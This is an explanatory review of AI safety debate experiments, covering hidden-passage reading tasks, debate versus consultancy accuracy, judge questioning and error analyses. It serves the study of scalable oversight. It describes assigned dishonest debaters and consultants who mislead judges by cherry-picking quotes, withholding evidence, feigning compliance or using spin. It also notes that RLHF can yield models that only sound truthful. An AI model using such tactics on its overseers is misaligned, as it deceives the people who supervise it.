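# How Human Judges Question, Weigh and Decide AI Safety Debates

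## How debate experiments with human judges are set up

In AI safety research, debate is a method for getting true answers from experts when their supervisor cannot check those answers directly. Two debaters who know a subject argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. Researchers hope to use the method on AI systems that know more than any person does. To find out whether it works, they run experiments in which people act as the judge and sometimes as the debaters.

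Debate experiments address scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise work that they cannot evaluate. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments for someone who does not understand the science. This reader cannot tell a correct report from one that is only plausible, and ordinary training can make this problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to earn high ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true from false, this training produces models that merely sound truthful.

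In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes the eventual aim as getting correct answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. Nobody can grade the answers to such questions, so experimenters use a substitute called sandwiching. They pick questions whose answers they know, put them to a judge who does not know, and measure how close the judge, helped by experts who may be misleading, comes to expert accuracy.

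### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game for training AI systems. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, so the judge does not have to consider everything relevant to the choice.

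The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also includes a rule to discourage lying, under which the judge should punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes. One exposed flaw is enough, even if the debater's other points stand. Michael and colleagues describe this as an automatic vote against a debater caught in a lie.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. They model the judge as an algorithm H that runs in time polynomial in the size of the question q. On its own, H can answer questions in the class P. If one agent supplies a proposed proof x and H checks it, H can answer questions in the larger class NP. If a second agent may reply with y, the first agent wins only when some x survives every possible reply, which is the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another quantifier. With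 perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, H can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and experiments are needed to test whether real people judge well enough.

In the original proposal, neither agent has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. In experiments with human judges, the experimenters instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one (from here on, the honest and the dishonest debater). Irving and colleagues recommended this for tests, partly because human debaters might otherwise be inclined to tell the truth. Michael and colleagues also dropped the rule about lies, because an honest debater can misread a story and say something false by mistake. They asked their judges only to estimate which answer the question's writer had marked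 as correct.

### The hidden-passage task

In 2018, AI systems could outperform a human judge on few tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that they know more than the judge instead of reasoning better. Their own trial used images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images.

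For human judges, the hidden information is usually a short story. The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built to test language models on long texts. Freelance writers read texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) and wrote questions with four possible answers. One group of readers then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer, while another group had unlimited time. A question counted as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong and the untimed readers got it right. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard. The untimed readers also chose the best "distractor", the most tempting wrong answer. When new readers with unlimited time answered the hard questions, their majority vote was right 89.1% of the time.

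Michael and colleagues turned this into a debate task, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) adopted it with language models as debaters. Both studies took hard questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. They cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the best distractor. The debaters could read the whole story. The judge saw only the question, the two answers, and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted.

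General knowledge gives judges almost no help with questions about fiction. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. But Khan and colleagues found that people who saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60% of the time, so the wording does contain some clues.

Quotes are the judge's only direct access to the story. Software compares each quote with the story and marks it as verified if the words match. Khan and colleagues note that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

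Hiding the story completely also makes the judge depend on the debaters. In two 2022 experiments, Alicia Parrish and colleagues let judges look at the passage for 90 seconds, and short debates did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges learned more from skimming the passage than from the arguments, though the debates were also shorter and the judges could not ask questions.

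Khan and colleagues first tried using a judge less capable than the debaters. Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4, a stronger model, on general-knowledge exam questions, but the debates did not help. A judge with its own knowledge can disregard the debaters. Models assigned a wrong answer on such exams also tended to concede, whereas a long story usually contains something either side can quote. The drawback of withholding a story instead is that the judge lacks only the text. The task does not require judges to follow reasoning beyond their ability, as a layperson would have to when two chemists disagree.

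### One round of debate, one round of consultancy

In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge first reads the question and records a credence, the probability they give to each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement can have up to 750 characters, of which 250 may be verified quotes. The software withholds the statements until both are ready, because the dishonest debater often takes longer and the delay would be a clue. The judge reads them, writes comments or questions, and states a new credence, which the debaters can see. The judge then either ends the debate or accepts a small deduction from their score for another round. From the second round on, the debaters take turns. The quotes in one round can show the judge about 1.8% of an average story, and a whole debate between people revealed 3.5%.

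Consultancy is the comparison condition. The judge talks with a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one otherwise. The judge does not know which answer is correct. They take turns until the judge stops. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, 1,500 characters with 500 of quotes, so that a round contains as much argument as a round of debate.

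Michael and colleagues publish one question under both conditions, chosen to illustrate the difference. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The question is whether he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans (correct) or wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States", and after the opening statements the judge put 70% on the wrong answer. The honest debater then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice stolen from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge noticed that this evidence came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it, and after three rounds put 99% on the correct answer.

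In the consultancy, the expert argued for the wrong answer and relied on the same line about a disturbance. The judge asked for the opening and closing passages of the story, and asked what a dishonest debater would quote for the other side. The expert mentioned the Cubans' arrest and called it a "tough sell", but never quoted the planted invoice. After eleven speeches, the judge put 60% on the wrong answer and remarked that evidence might be hidden.

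Consultancy is a useful comparison for debate because it keeps the expert, the story and the questioning but removes the opponent, so a difference in accuracy points to what the opponent contributes. Michael and colleagues also intend it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person rates one system that may be misleading them. Because right and wrong answers are evenly split, a judge who guesses scores 50% in either condition. The even split also makes consultancy a pessimistic baseline, since an ordinary AI assistant may be right much more than half the time. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore doesn't measure its lead over simply asking a model.

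Researchers have since criticized consultancy as a baseline and tested a variant called "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a case for each answer but no rebuttals (both cited in *Confirmation bias*, 2025). Double consultancy was the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it.

### The two main studies

Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, the fewest that let a debater criticise the opponent in the second round and defend against criticism in the third. Both debaters wrote simultaneously in every round, with at most 150 words each. In the static half of the design, the judge only read a finished transcript, while in the interactive half the judge could comment between rounds. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant in the judge's place.

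| | Michael and colleagues (2023) | Khan and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters and consultants | People, mostly student competitive debaters; GPT-4 in separate sessions | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Judges | People from the same pool of 19 | 21 paid annotators |
| Judgments | 413 (154 debates and 96 consultancies with people, 87 and 76 with GPT-4) | 953 in the main test |
| Rounds | Judge decides; with people, on average 2.7 in debate and 4.0 in consultancy | Three |
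| Could judges speak? | Yes | Only in interactive sessions |
| Did judges learn the right answer? | After every session | During training only |

With human debaters, Michael and colleagues' judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, with judges choosing correctly in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotes it had already used and argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges benefited less from hearing an opponent and were less likely to be misled by a lone consultant. A few months later, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo draft 16 versions of each argument and used a model without access to the story to pick the most persuasive. Their human judges chose correctly in about 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

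Both studies found the same ten-point gap, but the evidence for it is weaker in the first. That study's result is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04, and 0.0487 after allowing for differences between judges), and the team added consultancy partway through data collection. Khan and colleagues found a significant advantage for debate in both the static and the interactive sessions, although their 953 judgments cover just 47 questions. The absolute accuracies can't be compared across the two studies because the questions, judges and debate lengths differed.

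Khan and colleagues also varied the experts' skill, this time with language models as judges. More persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy, and more persuasive consultants lowered it. Michael cautions that consultants persuaded the model judge too easily, since it sided with them about 90% of the time. He reports that the debate result held in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used a better-calibrated judge and models trained to debate.

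All these figures depend on how capable the debaters were at the time. Michael and colleagues collected their data between February and August 2023, and Khan and colleagues began their main test that December, with models now several generations old. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that even their student debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that a stronger debater would find. Researchers still compare debate with consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' accuracy after a session with the accuracy of their prior beliefs. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it (51.25% before, 48.75% after). In Michael and colleagues' study, by contrast, judges scored well above chance even with consultancy.

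## Whether letting the judge speak improves accuracy

Khan and colleagues directly compared human judges who could speak to the debaters with judges who only read the debate, and found that those who could speak were no more accurate. Their experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the older studies differ from one another in too many ways to settle the question. Speaking ought to help, since only the judge knows what he or she has not understood. In an interactive debate, the judge can ask for a missing quote, point to a contradiction or tell the debaters which claim still seems doubtful.

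### Debates the judge could only read

Two studies from 2022 did not let the judge speak. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used debates with one argument for each answer and no replies. Fourteen freelance writers read stories from the QuALITY dataset and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, supported by one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended, and 50 cents when the chosen answer was incorrect, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

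The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with each passage. Depending on the condition, they saw the passage alone, with the excerpts, or with both excerpts and arguments. Accuracy rose with the excerpts, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. On the questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers (about half), judges scored 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% when they also had the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. These 21 judges were no more or less accurate than those who used the arguments.

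Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently, so that neither side exposed the other's flaws. They tested this in a second study. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired new writers to attack the existing arguments, and most of the counter-arguments that they checked did respond to the other side. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the better half of a pool of 32, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. (Michael and colleagues later described both studies as using a 90-second limit, but it applied only to the one-turn debates.)

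Judges in the two-turn study could also abstain. The first bonus scheme made abstaining worthwhile only for judges less than 60% sure. Under it, judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the passage and excerpts, and 72.2% after also reading the arguments and counter-arguments, a drop that was not statistically significant. Wrong answers rose from 17.5% to 20.7%. When Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold to 75%, about 83% of final answers, excluding abstentions, were correct with or without the arguments.

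These results show how much arguments help a judge who can already read the passage. No condition let judges ask questions, so neither study tested whether doing so would have made the debates helpful.

### The New York University pilots

Michael and colleagues also tried debates with a silent judge, in pilots that began in autumn 2022. The debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. The format confused the debaters, who could not always tell whether they had refuted a point well enough to move on. An opponent could then bait them into arguing it again. It also confused the judges, who sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody addressed. Debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. Michael and colleagues compare this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what someone without your information can and cannot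 see.

The team responded by letting the judge comment, show a credence and end the debate, but only some of the pilots' problems require questions from the judge to fix. Debates ended early because the debaters chose when to stop, and a fixed number of rounds would also have prevented this. A debater could see from the judge's credence that a point had failed to convince, without a written comment. The misunderstandings are the best argument for letting judges ask questions. But Michael and colleagues report the pilots as observations that guided their design, without accuracy figures, so it is unclear from them how often a misunderstanding led to a wrong decision.

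### Why the university's success does not settle it

Michael and colleagues suspect that judge interaction helped their debates succeed where the 2022 debates had not, but the length of the debates and the judge's access to the story changed at the same time:

| | Judge's view of the story | Arguments from each side | Could the judge speak? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | One | No | No clear gain over excerpts alone |
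| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, up to five minutes per judgment | One, then a counter-argument | No | No significant difference from excerpts alone |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotes only | Judge decides; 2.7 rounds on average | Yes | 84%, against 74% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, static debate | Quotes only | Three | No | About 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive debate | Quotes only | Three | Yes, twice | About 88% |

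Leaving the number of rounds open may matter, apart from how many rounds take place. In the open-ended debates, a debater who lied always risked another round in which the opponent could expose the lie. Michael and colleagues think this made the arguments more reliable. An extra turn by itself may do little, since model judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates.

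The two studies also differed in whom they recruited and what they compared. Parrish and colleagues hired freelance writers and tested whether arguments helped judges more than excerpts alone. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly competitive debaters and tested whether judges did better with two experts than with one. Their judges could speak in both debate and consultancy, so the ten-point gap between those conditions does not measure what speaking contributes.

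The static debates run by Khan and colleagues help to separate these causes. Their silent judges could not see the story and still did far better than people who saw only a question and its two answers. Since debate can help a silent judge, the judge's silence is unlikely to explain the failures of 2022. The judge's access to the passage is a more likely explanation, although Khan and colleagues also used longer debates and different debaters.

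### The direct comparison

Khan and colleagues gave every judge the same 47 questions but varied the format of each question. One judge might read a static debate about a story while another took part in an interactive debate on the same question. They assigned the formats using a Latin square, which rotates them across questions and judges so that no format gets the easy questions. They also generated a new transcript for each session, so two judges with the same question and format still saw different arguments.

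In the interactive debates, the judge could write a statement to either or both debaters after each of the first two rounds. The debaters then had to take the new transcript into account, and the judge waited 30 to 60 seconds for their next arguments. The two formats were otherwise the same, so a difference in accuracy would have been due to the judge's statements.

Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate in the two formats. They call this surprising, because judges could steer the interactive debates towards whatever they were most unsure about. Their first pilot also tested both formats, with 567 judgments on 32 questions. Pooling the pilots with the main test gave results comparable to those from the main test alone. However, the models, prompts and word limits changed from one pilot to the next, so the pooled data are a less controlled test of whether speaking improves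 accuracy.

In the "static" consultancy sessions, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant. Comparing them with the interactive sessions therefore tests whether a person or a model should ask the questions, and leaves open whether the judge needs questions at all. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference in this comparison either.

Weak evidence suggests that human judges did slightly better when they could ask questions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clearer in the static sessions (p = 0.001) than in the interactive ones (p = 0.048). Since debate accuracy was the same in both, and the formats had similar numbers of sessions, judges were probably somewhat more accurate in consultancy when they asked the questions. But comparing two p-values does not replace a direct test of the difference.

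Interaction lowered accuracy when the judges were language models. Khan and colleagues tested this on 400 questions and found no benefit for any judge model. GPT-4-Turbo asked the judge's questions in every case, and the other models only read the resulting transcripts and decided. The drop may therefore come from one model's poor questions, and it is weak evidence of what a person would ask.

A more recent test with a newer model also found no benefit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debates about code and logic puzzles, where the judge can see the whole problem and a critic accepts or disputes a proposed solution. In preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy, and the researchers left questions out of the main study. The description of the method mentions this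 result in one sentence and doesn't give the size of the effect.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A finding of no difference is only as informative as the experiment is large. Khan and colleagues' 953 judgments cover four formats, which gives about 238 for each. If judges are right 88% of the time in both debate formats, the standard error of the difference between them (its typical size from chance alone) is

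√(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 238) ≈ 0.030.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 5.8 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with accuracy rising from 88% to almost 94% when the judge can speak, or falling to about 82%. Judges chose wrongly in 12% of the debates, so a gain of six points would halve their errors.

The experiment rules out a benefit as large as the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy, but it had limited power to detect smaller effects. If letting the judge speak improved accuracy by five points, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference slightly less than half the time. Detecting a three-point gain in four out of five attempts would take about 1,600 judgments per format, nearly seven times as many as Khan and colleagues had.

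This calculation also treats every judgment as independent, although each of the 47 questions supplied about five judgments per format. The repetition matters less because every question appeared in both formats, so a hard question lowers both accuracies and cancels out of the difference. Variation in how much speaking helps does not cancel. If judges' questions are very useful for some stories and useless for others, five judgments about one story carry less information about the average benefit than five judgments about different stories. If such variation produced a correlation of 0.2 among the judgments on one question in one format, the margin would grow from 5.8 to nearly eight points. The 0.2 is illustrative, since Khan and colleagues do not report the correlation. The experiment also reused its 21 judges, and some of them may benefit more than others from speaking.

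When Khan and colleagues combined several judges' decisions on the same question, debate accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%. Individual judges evidently had room to do better, so the questions were not too easy for an improvement to show.

### Why speaking may not have helped

The simplest explanation is that the opponent already asks what the judge would ask. An opponent who has read the story knows which passage undermines a claim, while the judge can only guess that such a passage exists. The sessions about "The Cool War" fit this explanation. In the debate, the honest debater produced the passage about the planted invoice, but in the consultancy, the judge asked for opposing evidence and never saw it.

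If this is right, the judge's questions should matter more in consultancy, where nobody else will ask them. The p-values above weakly support this. So does a result with model judges, whose accuracy rose with extra rounds in consultancy but not in debate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the accumulating questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. But longer consultancies also contain more evidence. A better test would compare consultancy with and without questions, but neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues ran consultancies without them.

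Two chances to speak may be too few, because a judge who asks something after the second round gets one reply and cannot follow it up. Seven of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the pilots said that debates of more than three rounds would be useful. But the university's judges did not use many more turns. With human debaters, they sent the debate back for another round fewer than two times on average. They could, however, continue when an answer was unsatisfactory and stop when going on was not worthwhile, whereas a fixed limit gives every judge the same two turns regardless of how many are needed.

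Weak debaters may also be a cause, since a good question helps little if the debater answers it badly. Michael and colleagues' judges often complained that they could not reliably get new quotes out of GPT-4, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. Khan and colleagues saw similar problems while developing their debaters, which sometimes failed to engage with the judge.

In their main test, though, ignored questions explain few of the wrong decisions. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a judge got wrong, about 57. The honest debater had failed to address the judge's questions in only 5% of them, or about three debates, and the share remains small even if all of the silent debates are excluded. In 67% of the wrong decisions, the honest debater had used the evidence poorly, usually by overlooking a quote that would have helped. A judge who has never seen the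 story cannot ask for that specific quote, and can at best direct the debater to the right part of the text. Stronger debaters might make better use of such questions, or they might find the quote without being asked.

The judges may also have needed more practice. Each did 24 training sessions, six in each format, and learned the right answer afterwards. They then did another 24 sessions without seeing the answers, and got no feedback in the main test either. So they had only six interactive debates with feedback from which to learn which questions work. Michael and colleagues' judges, by contrast, learned the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Khan and colleagues' result therefore applies to judges with little training in questioning, and practised questioners might do better.

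Both debaters see the judge's questions, so the dishonest one learns what the judge doubts and can prepare an answer. The replies might help some judges while better-targeted lies mislead others, and average accuracy would barely change. This is only a hypothesis, and Khan and colleagues do not report whether judges' questions helped honest and dishonest debaters equally. The lower accuracy of model judges would fit this hypothesis, but it would fit just as well if the questions were unhelpful.

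### Later studies and the case for keeping questions

A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that randomly assigned human judges to speak or stay silent. Recent experiments have mostly tested other things. For example, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate works better than consultancy for judges who already hold a view.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In its main debate condition, participants became more accurate after reading a finished transcript, without asking any questions. In another condition, participants read the debate, gave an answer, and then discussed the question over three short turns with two language models, one arguing for each side. Their accuracy was 54.3% after reading and 57.1% after the conversation, a difference that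 could easily be due to chance. Because they had already read the arguments and chosen an answer before the conversation, their questions could not shape the debate from the start. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answers for the same length of time without talking to anyone.

Michael and colleagues nevertheless recommend letting judges interact with debaters in future debate systems. They made this recommendation in 2023, before Khan and colleagues published their comparison, and only part of it depends on accuracy in the hidden-passage task. They want judges to be able to demand clarification and require an answer to a particular claim. They also want researchers to be able to try different rules during a debate. For example, a judge could announce that any exposed lie will count heavily against the debater who told it. Khan and colleagues allowed free-form statements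 but did not test specific rules like this, so their null result does not show that such rules are useless.

The recommendation to use interactive debates must justify the extra effort they require from judges. An interactive debate needs the judge's attention between rounds, and its transcript is shaped by that judge's particular doubts, whereas a static transcript needs a person only at the end and can be read by any number of judges. For collecting many decisions on clear questions, the present evidence favours the static format, because silent judges did as well as those who could speak, with less effort.

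The case for letting the judge speak is stronger when the question is unclear. Every QuALITY question has a fixed answer, but someone who brings their own question to an AI system may have left out a detail that changes the answer, such as why they are asking or what they intend to do with the result. Michael and colleagues point out that the debaters might have to ask for this information before they can argue usefully, and warn that a dishonest debater could use the exchange to talk the person into a misleading version of the question. The hidden-passage task tests neither possibility, because the judge's circumstances don't change what happened in the story.

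## Weighing what debaters say and spotting dishonesty

Both main studies examined the cases in which judges decided wrongly. In these cases, judges had often overlooked something the honest debater said, and honest debaters had often left out evidence that would have helped their case. But neither study coded the correct decisions in the same way as the wrong ones, so they don't show which habits make a judge more likely to err.

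### How the researchers coded wrong decisions

Michael and colleagues tagged every session between people that ended in a wrong decision. The four team members who did the tagging had all debated and judged in the experiment. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' written explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. They pooled static and interactive debates.

In both studies a single decision could receive several tags, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Wrong debates received about 2.4 tags each in the first study and 1.8 in the second.

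| Problem in wrongly decided debates | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | | |
| Missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Ended after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Misread the question | 17% | No such tag |
| Decided on superficial behaviour | 13% | No such tag |
| Swayed by rhetoric | 8% | No such tag |
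| Changed sides and ended at once | 8% | No such tag |
| Invalid logic, or chose an answer by accident | No such tag | 2% and 4% |
| **Honest debater** | | |
| Used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Said something false that the opponent exposed | 8% | No such tag |
| Took part in a confusing debate | 4% | 9% |
| Ignored the judge's questions | No such tag | 5% |
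| **Question** | | |
| Correct answer hard to show with quotes | No such tag | 26% |
| Correct answer only implied by the story | 4% | 14% |
| Turned on small differences in meaning | 8% | No such tag |
| Faulty question or answer | 13% | No such tag |

The first column is based on few cases. Its percentages all fit a total of 24 wrongly judged debates (11 of 24 is 46%, and 9 of 24 is 38%), which also matches 84% accuracy over 154 debates. The consultancy percentages fit 25 wrong decisions. Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong decisions, about 57 of them in debates.

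With so few cases, chance could explain much of the difference between the columns. The 95% confidence interval for the 46% runs from about 28% to 65%, and its difference from Khan and colleagues' 67% is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08). The gap in mistaken intuitions, 29% against 5%, is harder to explain by chance. It may come from the definitions, or the student debaters may have been better than GPT-4-Turbo at exploiting what a judge already expected.

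### Which errors a better judge could avoid

A judge could avoid missing a clear argument or misreading the question by rereading both the question and the transcript before deciding, without any help from the debaters. Judges have more trouble noticing their own mistaken intuitions, but they can at least check whether a belief about the story came from a quote or from a guess.

However, when the honest debater uses evidence poorly and overlooks the best passage, even a careful judge sees a weak case for the right answer and cannot know that a stronger one exists.

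An honest debater's failure to answer the opponent lies between these cases, because the debater should have replied, but a judge who can speak may also demand a reply. Neither side can do much about a faulty question or an answer that the story only implies.

The two studies differ in who received most of the tags. For every 100 wrong debates, Michael and colleagues assigned about 138 tags to judges and 79 to honest debaters. Khan and colleagues assigned about 36 to judges and 107 to honest debaters. Part of the difference comes from the lists of tags, since the New York list included more kinds of judge error. Khan and colleagues also fixed the debates at three rounds, so judges couldn't end them early. Without the tags for early endings and last-minute changes of mind, the New York judges still have 105 tags for every 100 wrong debates. The most likely remaining explanation is that GPT-4-Turbo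 chose quotes less well than the students did, although Khan and colleagues also screened their judges more carefully.

Because the tags overlap, the tag counts don't show how many wrong decisions a better judge would have prevented. Of the New York debates, 9 had an inattentive judge and 11 had an honest debater who used evidence poorly. These two groups could together include anywhere from 11 to 20 different debates.

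Hindsight probably inflates the debaters' share as well. A coder who knows the right answer and has the whole story can usually find a quote that would have strengthened the honest debater's case. Finding the dishonest debater's missed chances is much harder because, as Michael and colleagues point out, a coder would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. The tables therefore include only the honest debaters' lapses, even though lapses by dishonest debaters may have let some judges reach the right answer by luck.

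### Verified quotes

In Khan and colleagues' survey, 13 of the 16 judges who replied (81%) said they mostly used quotes to decide during the pilots. These answers were self-reported, and the survey did not check whether judges who relied on quotes were more accurate.

An experiment with model judges supports the habit. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo experts present only quotes, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the model judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Free text let the dishonest expert explain the evidence away. The researchers kept the arguments anyway, because people find them more natural to read and real systems will use them. The result also fits the one-turn debates of 2022, in which adding arguments to excerpts did not help the judges, although those judges were human and could look at the story.

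Seeing more quoted text does not by itself make judges more accurate. Human consultants quoted more new text per round than a pair of human debaters (402 characters versus 362) and revealed more of the story by the end (5.8% versus 3.5%), yet their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when an informed opponent cannot refute it, even if nobody quotes the text that proves it.

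Verification also guarantees less than it may seem to. Khan and colleagues' software checks whether the quote's string of words appears in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, so a quote that had lost its question mark would still pass. A match does not confirm that the character who speaks the words is truthful, that the next sentence doesn't change their meaning, or that they support the debater's claim.

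A judge handled this well in a debate about the story "Cosmic Yo-Yo." The question was what gave a woman named Starre the right to claim an asteroid. The honest debater quoted her explanation that small asteroids belong, by common law, to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater said that Starre's grandfather had bought the asteroid and that she was lying. This debater also had verified quotes, but they were mostly about people's names and family ties. The judge asked for evidence of the purchase and of the lie, received neither, and gave the correct answer a 99% probability.

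Judges who rely on quotes are most likely to be misled when a single vivid line supports the wrong answer and the right answer depends on the whole plot. Both research teams chose questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or so of context. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to show with quotes. The presence of quotes is also less informative when the debaters are better. Stronger models used more verified quotes and fewer invented ones, so with two strong debaters the judge can expect genuine text on both sides.

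### Unanswered points

When one debater makes a damaging point and the other ignores it, a judge may reasonably suspect that no good answer exists. The judge of the "Cool War" debate suspected this and was right. But honest debaters also leave points unanswered, as they did in 21% and 26% of the debates that judges decided wrongly. They may have misjudged what mattered or run out of their 750 characters.

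Irving and colleagues warn against treating every dropped point as a concession. In competitive debating, a speaker loses credit for failing to answer all of the opponent's arguments. In their proposal, refuting one argument is enough, because a short debate has to narrow to the most disputed point. They thought judges might find this unintuitive and need explicit instruction. For example, a judge may still believe a debater's moving point after seeing the same debater's weaker point exposed as misleading. Most of the New York participants came from competitive debating, so they may have brought its convention about unanswered arguments with them.

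Speaking order matters too. After the opening statements in the New York debates, debater A always spoke before debater B, and the judge could then end the debate, so A may not have had a turn to answer B's latest point. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant bias towards the second speaker when models debate in sequence. A judge can correct for this by counting silence against a debater only when that debater has had a chance to reply.

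### Evasiveness and manner

Some judges treated reluctance to quote as a sign of dishonesty. In a consultancy about the story "Muck Man", the consultant argued that people became "changelings", whose bodies were adapted to other planets, mainly to gain superhuman powers. The judge repeatedly asked for the text between two earlier quotes. The consultant supplied pieces of it but left out the statement that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. When the judge insisted on the complete passage, the consultant produced it. The judge then put 90% on the correct answer, which was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, and cited the consultant's "dodginess around the quotes" as one reason.

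The gap in that passage was informative because the judge had asked for specific text and the expert had room to quote it. Without those conditions, missing quotes may reflect only the character limit. With GPT-4, however, the New York participants took it as a sign of dishonesty when the model used very few quotes, because they found it "bad at spin".

In their feedback sessions, the same participants noted that a dishonest consultant could benefit from acting compliant, and advised judges not to trust an expert merely for engaging with them. Candour can also mislead judges. In a consultancy about "The Soul Eaters", an honest consultant conceded that parts of the wrong answer were true, and the judge's credence in the right answer fell from 67% to 41%. It recovered to 90% only after the consultant explained that this attempt to be fair had been confusing.

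Clear writing is also a poor guide to sincerity. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But in direct comparisons, the arguments they made against their own beliefs were rated higher in quality, especially for clarity and relevance. Because a model's beliefs can be false, these results are more about sincerity than about truth.

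### Should judges punish exposed lies?

Under the 2018 proposal, a debater caught lying would be penalized even if the result then failed to answer the original question. Michael and colleagues read this penalty as an automatic vote against the liar and left it out of their instructions. Their judges still usually decided strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

How much an exposed falsehood should count depends on how often each kind of debater produces one. In terms of odds,

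odds of dishonesty after = odds before × P(exposed falsehood | dishonest) / P(exposed falsehood | honest).

Suppose, for illustration, that opponents expose a falsehood in 30% of dishonest debaters' cases and 5% of honest ones'. An exposed falsehood then multiplies the odds of dishonesty by six, so a judge who was undecided should now be 86% sure that the exposed debater is the dishonest one. But if the rest of the evidence favoured that debater by nine to one, and is independent of the falsehood, the debater still has a 60% chance of being right, and an automatic vote against them would probably be wrong.

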